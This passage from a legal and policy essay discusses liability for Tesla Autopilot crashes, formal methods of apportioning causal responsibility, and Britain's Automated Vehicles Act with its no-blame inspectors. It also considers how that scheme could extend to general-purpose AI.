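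Tesla's lawyers complained that nobody could tell which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury had accepted. This seriously limits a verdict's use in making cars safer, because the carmaker learns what it owes but not which feature to change. In 2017, by contrast, the NTSB named the features it wanted changed.

### Disputes over the evidence

The most damaging dispute concerned a "collision snapshot" of what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash, then marked the copy on the car for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then said the data had been on its servers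 all along.

Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Bloom found too little evidence that the failure was intentional, though she ordered Tesla to repay the cost of retrieving the data. She also ruled that the dispute could not justify punitive damages, but allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed it knew Autopilot was defective. Jurors may have found it hard to consider the dispute for one purpose and not the other. If a public investigator had secured the data on the night of the crash, the trial could have focused on the car and the driver.

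Jurors saw more of NHTSA's work than of the NTSB's. The law bars the use of the NTSB's board reports in damages suits. The plaintiffs argued that this bar did not cover reports on other crashes, but Bloom ruled that it did, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). She let the plaintiffs use 211 crash reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger. Tesla objects that those crashes differed too much from McGee's.

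Tesla also objects to the use of statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, who said in 2016 that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem". McGee did not rely on these statements when he bought the car, so they are poor evidence of what caused his mistake, though they may have shaped what ordinary buyers expected.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

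Business groups and three state attorneys general support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one new safety feature but not several others, which would discourage companies from adding any. It also points out that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions. Like Scherer's criticism of juries, this is a fair warning about judging a design from a single crash. It is a weaker argument against a location limit, which would only have switched off Autopilot where Tesla itself advised against using it.

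The punitive damages are easier to attack. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury found McGee mainly responsible. A company can behave outrageously and still cause less than half of the harm, so that finding alone does not rule out punitive damages. But Florida law requires clear evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another fatal Autopilot crash, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical.

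The percentages of fault could also affect the punitive damages, which Florida generally caps at three times compensatory damages. Tesla says the cap is three times its own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million in losses, it would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

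### The 2026 crash in Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB began its own within days.

In its preliminary report, published on 15 July, the NTSB agreed with the local police that the driver had overridden the system (McClenagan, 2026, *Preliminary NTSB findings*). The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee, by contrast, had pressed his no more than 20 percent of the way, which left part of Autopilot working.

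This finding makes it much less likely that the software drove into the house by itself, but it does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. The accelerator data would be the same whether the driver mistook the pedal for the brake, misunderstood what the car was doing or was reckless. These explanations call for different remedies, so it would be a mistake to take "overrode" to mean that the driver was at fault.

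### Computing shares from causes

The Miami jury did not explain how it arrived at shares of 67 and 33 percent. Two mathematical methods can calculate such shares from an account of what caused an accident.

Suppose a self-driving car has a defective pedestrian detector that fails whenever it is night or the car is going faster than 40 km/h. The operator drove at night against the developer's instructions. An independent tester had wrongly cleared the car for 60 km/h, and without that clearance the car would have stayed at 40. The car hit a pedestrian at night at 60 km/h, causing 6 million in damages.

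The crash required the defect and at least one of the other two failures:

crash = defective detector AND (night driving OR clearance for 60 km/h)

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a "degree of responsibility" in 2004. A party's act is decisive if changing it alone would have prevented the crash. If it was not decisive, count the fewest other changes needed to make it so, and call this number *k*. The party's degree of responsibility is:

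1 / (*k* + 1)

If the developer's detector had worked, it would have prevented the crash whatever the other two did, so *k* = 0 and the developer's degree of responsibility is 1.

Driving by day would not have prevented the crash on its own, because the detector would also have failed at 60 km/h in daylight. It would have prevented the crash if the tester had also refused the clearance. The operator's choice therefore becomes decisive after one other change, so *k* = 1 and the operator's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The tester's degree is also 1/2, because refusing the clearance would have prevented the crash only if the operator had also driven by day.

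These degrees add up to 2, because the method was not designed to divide a bill. To use them for that purpose, divide each by 2:

- developer: 1/2 × 6 million = 3 million
- operator: 1/4 × 6 million = 1.5 million
- tester: 1/4 × 6 million = 1.5 million

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the proceeds of cooperation, divides responsibility differently. The calculation starts with all three parties acting properly, then introduces their failures one at a time. The failure that turns a safe trip into a crash is the decisive one. The process is repeated for every possible order of the failures.

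| Order in which the failures are introduced | Decisive failure |
|---|---|
| Developer, operator, tester | Operator's |
| Developer, tester, operator | Tester's |
| Operator, developer, tester | Developer's |
| Operator, tester, developer | Developer's |
| Tester, developer, operator | Developer's |
| Tester, operator, developer | Developer's |

The developer is decisive in four of the six orders, and the operator and tester are decisive in one each. The developer's share is therefore 2/3, so it would pay 4 million. The operator and tester each have a 1/6 share and would pay 1 million each.

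The developer pays 1 million more under the Shapley value, although both methods use the same facts. Someone therefore has to choose between them on grounds other than engineering evidence.

Suppose further tests showed that the detector failed only when it was dark and the car was going faster than 40 km/h, rather than when either was true. All three failures would then have been necessary, and both methods would charge each party 2 million. This would save the developer 1 million or 2 million, depending on the method, so the tests are worth paying for.

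The same is true of the Key Largo crash. If the crash required both McGee's inattention and Autopilot's design, both methods would split the damages equally. If McGee would have crashed in the same way without Autopilot, Tesla's share would be zero. Florida law required the jury to compare fault, so it is not surprising that its 67–33 split matches neither result.

### Why these shares do not measure fault

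The calculations don't account for what anyone knew. The developer in the example would pay the same whether it had tested the detector thoroughly and missed the defect or had found the defect and hidden the results. Most people would consider hiding the results far worse.

Chockler and Halpern also define a "degree of blame", which takes account of what a party believed beforehand. If the developer had thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that its degree of responsibility would be 1, its degree of blame would be 0.01. But a developer could reduce its blame by avoiding tests that might raise its estimate of the risk. To prevent this, the calculation would have to use what the developer should have known, which is a legal and moral question.

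The operator's share of responsibility, 1/2 or 1/6, also doesn't depend on how much control the driver had. It would be the same whether the operator's driver chose to go out at night for convenience, was taking an injured colleague to hospital, or drove because an employer had threatened to dismiss them for refusing.

The largest omission from both methods is duty. If the developer had never warned against night driving, the operator might have done nothing wrong, but both methods would produce the same shares. If someone included the pedestrian among the parties, they would also assign her a share equal to the developer's, because there would have been no accident if she had stayed at home. She should obviously be left out because she was entitled to be there, which no formula about causes can establish.

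Another party's carelessness can also change what the others pay. Suppose the detector also fails when its lens is dirty, and a maintenance firm forgot to clean it. Under the Shapley value, the operator's payment would fall from 1 million to 500,000 and the developer's would rise from 4 million to 4.5 million, even though neither company behaved differently.

These methods are therefore best used as a check. If a jury assigned 90 percent of the responsibility to a party whose failure was neither decisive nor especially careless, the calculation would be a good reason to ask why.

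### When one party cannot pay

Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's percentage of fault. Under joint and several liability, which the EU's new directive uses, the victim can still collect the full amount from any one liable party. The difference matters most when one of those parties is bankrupt or uninsured.

Suppose a court assigns half the fault to the developer and a quarter each to the operator and tester. If the developer is bankrupt, the other two split its share equally under joint and several liability.

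| Rule | Operator pays | Tester pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Joint and several liability | 3 million | 3 million | 6 million |

If the operator were also bankrupt, the victim would receive 1.5 million under the first rule. Under the second, the tester would owe all 6 million despite bearing only a quarter of the fault.

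The argument for joint liability is that someone has to bear any share of the damages that can't be collected, and the victim did nothing wrong. The objection is that it encourages lawyers to look for a rich defendant who played a small part in the accident. This objection is a good reason to limit what an independent tester owes, but a weaker reason to excuse a large developer.

Florida mostly abolished joint and several liability in 2006, so Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. McGee's 67 percent came to about $86 million, more than almost any private driver could pay. Under the old rule, Tesla could have owed up to the full $129 million, less any reduction for McGee's settlement. Punitive damages are separate under either rule.

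Under either rule, a legislature could require developers and operators to carry insurance before the car goes on the road, so that fewer shares go unpaid.

### What an agency can settle and what needs a court

An expert agency is the right body to establish how an accident happened. In the worked example, it could test the detector at different speeds and light levels to determine whether speed, light or both made it fail. It could also find out whether the car would have kept to 40 km/h without the tester's clearance. In a case like McGee's, it could compare how often people look away with and without Autopilot. This would not prove what McGee would have done, but it would be better evidence than one expert's opinion of his state of mind.

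The agency should publish these facts separately from its conclusions, as the NTSB does, so that a court can use them. It should also state how uncertain each technical finding is. If the evidence can't show whether either cause alone was enough to produce the crash or both were needed, assigning a precise percentage of responsibility would be misleading.

A safety regulator can decide some questions of duty before anyone is hurt. For example, NHTSA could write a rule on whether driver-assistance systems must switch off on unsuitable roads. The Miami jury had to judge Autopilot's design without such a rule.

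Courts are better placed than an agency to decide whether a particular company or person failed in a duty, because that often depends on disputed testimony, which each side needs a chance to challenge. Courts also have to set the shares of fault, apply the rule for a party that cannot pay, and decide whether anyone deserves punishment. An agency could tell a court that the operator's night driving and the tester's clearance were equally important causes. The court might still assign the tester a larger share of the fault if the operator had made one bad decision and the tester had signed the clearance without running the test.

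## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and no-blame investigation

The Miami jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the car's driver six years after the crash. Britain has tried to settle much of the question of responsibility before self-driving cars go on sale. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a named company responsible for how a car drives itself, and the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires an insurer to pay the victims first. Separate inspectors will investigate crashes without blaming anyone.

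The scheme is not yet fully in operation. The Transport Secretary cannot authorise a car as self-driving until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. In June, a junior transport minister announced a consultation on the draft (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*), which closed on 9 September. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

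### Who answers for the driving

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways in clear weather and fail for city streets. The Act's safety principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Tesla in the Key Largo crash would have failed the test, because the driver was supposed to watch the road while using Autopilot.

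Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must keep the car up to the standard of the test for as long as the car is authorised, and a public register lists the company's name. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. A driverless taxi also needs a licensed operator to watch for and respond to problems during the journey.

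While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with speeding, dangerous driving or any other offence that arises from the way the car drives. The user must still hold a licence, stay awake and sober, insure the car and pay any tolls. The user may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone. It is a crime to switch on the system when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. Anyone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside its approved conditions loses the immunity for how it drives.

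This division follows *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms. They wanted a clear line between cars that need a driver's attention and cars that don't, because people are bad at passively watching a machine. German law expects users to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects them to respond to emergency vehicles. The Law Commissions rejected both rules because someone who has been told not to watch the road may not notice either.

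The regulator will still depend on what the company tells it, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The Act therefore makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it has required. The maximum rises to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of accident that the missing information would have warned about. The government can also require each company to nominate a person responsible for its information, who is also guilty of the company's offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, but withholding a result like Boeing's ten-second simulator test would be a crime only if a rule or request covered it, or if leaving it out made something the company did submit misleading.

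### A crash during a handover

Suppose a woman joins a motorway at 17:00, driving herself. At 17:02 she switches on the self-driving system and starts a film. At 17:31:00 the car detects fog ahead, which its system cannot handle. It switches off the film and uses lights, sound and vibration to issue a "transition demand", a request that she take over. She has ten seconds. At 17:31:10 the time runs out and the car sounds another alert.

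Who answers for a collision with a van depends on when it happens and what she has done.

| Time of the collision | What she has done | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| 17:31:06 | She has not yet taken over | She is immune, and the regulator deals with the company |
| 17:31:08 | She took over a second earlier, with the car already too close to the van to stop | She is immune if she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could |
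| 17:31:14 | She ignored the request, and the car drove on into the van | She has lost her immunity, but regains it if the car broke the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond |
| 17:33:00 | She has been driving for two minutes and is looking at her phone | She is responsible like any other driver |

At 70 mph the car covers about 313 metres in ten seconds, and it has to drive safely throughout. It must therefore recognise problems well in advance or slow down. Under this scheme, the last-moment alerts in the Key Largo and Tempe crashes would not have shifted responsibility to the drivers.

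The Act doesn't specify how long the handover should last. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The Law Commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need, though reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate. They wanted each company to justify the time it chose. A company could also hand back control whenever driving became difficult, so the regulator should count handover requests as well as crashes.

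The weakest part of the arrangement is that, to claim immunity, the woman must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the ten seconds had not run out. The car's records would probably settle both points, but the company may hold them, and it benefits if she was driving. Tesla, for example, long denied that it had the Key Largo data. The government can require companies to collect and share such data, and it should make sure that an accused user gets it too. Her burden is lighter in the 17:31:14 case. She needs only enough evidence to raise the possibility that the car mishandled her failure to respond, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

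### The insurer pays first

Suppose the van driver's injuries in the 17:31:06 collision cost him £400,000. Under the 2018 Act, the car's insurer owes him that money because the car caused the accident while driving itself. He does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* explains that this rule is meant to spare people a long and costly claim against the manufacturer.

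The van driver's own carelessness would reduce his compensation. If a court found him 25 percent responsible because he was driving without lights, he would receive £300,000. The woman could claim for her own injuries too, unless the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. If she had knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update and this directly caused the crash, her policy could exclude her own losses. The insurer would still have to pay the van driver, but could then recover the money from her if the policy allowed it.

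Once the insurer has settled with the van driver, it can pursue anyone else who was liable to him, such as the developer or a garage that misaligned a sensor. If it recovers more than it paid, the van driver gets the difference.

This makes it much less urgent to establish who or what caused the crash. The van driver can receive compensation before anyone knows why the car failed to detect him in the fog. Compulsory motor insurance covers both the woman's driving and the car's, so a dispute over exactly when the handover happened is less likely to delay his payment. An investigator can spend a year on the case, or report that the evidence is inconclusive, without leaving him to bear the loss.

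But somebody still has to find the cause for the right company to pay. An insurer has more money and better experts than an injured van driver, but it also has to show that the developer was liable. If it can't, it will probably raise premiums, and motorists will pay for the developer's mistake. The developer would then have less financial reason to fix the software, so the regulator would have to use penalties to restore that incentive.

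### The inspectors

The Act requires the Transport Secretary to appoint at least one inspector of automated vehicle incidents. An inspector's job is to find causes and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. Inspectors can investigate near misses as well as crashes.

The Act's inspectors can demand data and documents, order people not to disturb a wreck, and search premises with a warrant, or without one if the matter is urgent and waiting would undermine the investigation. Obstructing them or lying to them carries up to two years in prison. They can also require the police to share evidence and to let them interview a suspect before anyone else does.

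An inspector's report may contain facts from which readers can infer blame, but may not express an opinion about it. For example, it could state that the software failed to react to a van for four seconds, but not that the developer was negligent. This is a sensible compromise, because readers would learn little from a report that left out every fact suggesting blame.

Inspectors can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Vehicle Certification Agency will authorise cars, and a separate "in-use" regulator will monitor them and punish companies. The Department for Transport plans to prevent the in-use regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, so it will have to collect its own. But inspectors may use the regulators' evidence, which saves companies from answering the same request twice.

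The inspectors' formal independence is weaker than this separation suggests. They are civil servants, and the Transport Secretary sets their terms, receives their reports and has the power to authorise cars. An inspector who found that the government should never have authorised a car would be criticising the minister who appointed them. The Department says its inspectors will act independently, like the air, marine and rail investigators who also work inside it. They may well do so, but a fixed term and a legal duty to publish every report would protect them better.

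Much of the protection for witnesses is also unfinished. Disclosing an inspector's information without authority is an offence, but ministers can decide by regulation who may see that information and whether a court may use it. Before their first interview, British witnesses will need a rule as clear as the American bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits.

### Protected testimony in hospitals

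England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients, already has such a rule. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it generally may not disclose what hospital staff, patients or families tell it in an investigation. Exceptions include serious and continuing dangers to patients. Someone who wants the material for a lawsuit can ask the High Court, which weighs the interests of justice against the risk that future witnesses will stay silent.

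HSSIB recently began investigating ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Suppose it writes down the wrong dose and the doctor signs the note. If she told an investigator that she had stopped reading the drafts months ago because they were nearly always right, the hospital could check whether her colleagues had too. She is unlikely to volunteer this if her employer or a patient's lawyer can easily obtain a record of the interview.

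The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, set up by the medicines regulator, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, welcomed the idea that developers, healthcare providers, regulators and staff share responsibility for safety, along with "clear lines of accountability". She also welcomed a recommendation that manufacturers receive guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually behave when they use a device.

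Sharing responsibility is desirable, but it can easily make accountability unclear. When four organisations are responsible for checking a medical note drafted by software, each may assume that another has done it. The 2024 Act avoids this problem by making one company responsible for the driving and listing what the user still has to do. A hospital could similarly record who checks the software's error rate and how much time doctors get to read each note before switching the software on.

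The government plans to make HSSIB a distinct unit inside the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The Department for Transport expects HSSIB's purpose to stay the same. But even if the legal protection survives, a nurse may hesitate to confide in someone who works for the same organisation as the inspectors.

### The argument over blame

The case for no-blame investigation is that people tell the truth more readily when it won't be used to punish them. The Law Commission's *Comprehensive regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles proposed to Government* borrowed the idea from aviation. The Law Society of Scotland's *Rules of the driverless road* summarises the Law Commissions' related worry that very harsh penalties could encourage companies to cover up mistakes. Candour is especially valuable with self-driving cars because thousands of them may run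 the same software, so one engineer's honest account could lead to an update for all of them.

Victims' families have a serious objection. A human driver who killed someone by driving dangerously could face a criminal trial. If an authorised car did the same, the family would get compensation from an insurer and a report that expressed no opinion on blame, and the company might be fined. Some people who responded to the Law Commissions warned that the public wants bad driving punished and would not accept it from a machine. The size of the fine will matter, and the Department was still asking in its consultation whether a fixed maximum should be below £10 million, above £25 million or somewhere in between.

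Prosecutors, by contrast, worry that a suspect who speaks to an inspector first learns which questions matter and can prepare a better story for the police. The suspect might also confess to the inspector and then say nothing to the police, who may be unable to obtain the confession.

The best answer to both objections is to protect what people tell inspectors but not the underlying facts. The police should be able to examine the wreck, the car's data and the company's emails, whether or not an inspector has copies. Otherwise a company could hide a damaging document by handing it to the inspector. The 2024 Act already contains a narrower protection elsewhere. When the regulator compels someone to answer questions, prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against that person, except in cases about lying or obstruction. Inspectors' witnesses should have at least this protection, and probably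 HSSIB's stronger version, because an engineer may be as reluctant to incriminate a colleague as to incriminate themselves.

Alongside a no-blame investigation, the regulator can run its own inquiry, and a company that hid a known danger could still be prosecuted. The scheme treats concealment much more severely than honest mistakes, which is the right approach if the aim is to learn about faults early.

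Victims' advocates don't necessarily oppose this kind of inquiry either. In November 2023 the Victims' Commissioner, Baroness Newlove, pressed the government about its promise to create a no-blame investigation branch for ordinary road crashes. The roads minister replied that the branch would cover only automated vehicles for the time being (Opperman (2024), in *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport on the cancellation*). The government revived the wider plan in its *Road Safety Strategy* of January 2026. A bereaved family may value an investigation that explains the death, as long as it doesn't replace a prosecution.

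### Could the scheme cover general-purpose AI?

Assigning responsibility in advance works for cars because the task is narrow. One company can answer for a car's driving in approved conditions, and regulators can compare that driving with a competent human's. A general-purpose model has no such limits. For example, a developer trains the model, a second company builds a product on it, a hospital the developer may not know about uses the product, and a doctor decides what to ask.

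The closest equivalent would be to name a responsible company for each high-risk use. The company that sells a diagnostic product would be responsible for how the product performs in the settings the company had approved, even if it had licensed the model from someone else. It could then recover money from the developer if the model was at fault, much as the motor insurer can. This arrangement would not cover a doctor who pasted a scan into an ordinary chatbot, because nobody had offered the chatbot for that purpose. It also would not work well for open-weight models, because users can alter them.

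It would suit a developer that runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident, because a regulator could name that developer as the responsible company beforehand.

The handover rules transfer to AI agents better than the rest. Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, and the developer may later blame that person for clicking "yes". Under an approach borrowed from the Law Commissions, approval should shift responsibility only if the request was clear, the person had enough time to understand it, and the system would have stayed safe without an answer. The last condition is often easier for an agent to meet than for a car, because an agent can usually wait safely for permission to delete a database, while a car moving through fog still has to be controlled.

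Insurer-first compensation would be harder to copy. Motorists already had to buy insurance, so Parliament only needed to extend it to automated vehicles. A similar policy could cover a hospital's diagnostic software, but large cyberattacks would remain hard to insure against.

No-blame inspectors could start work on general-purpose AI without solving any of these problems, because they don't need to know in advance who is responsible. But they would need access to foreign developers' staff and records. The 2024 Act helps the transport regulator get such access by letting it require a company to do everything reasonable to produce an employee for questioning, even one with no other connection to Britain. A carmaker has a strong reason to comply, since it could lose its authorisation. The proposed British AI regulator would have the same leverage only if developers needed its permission to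 sell their models in Britain.
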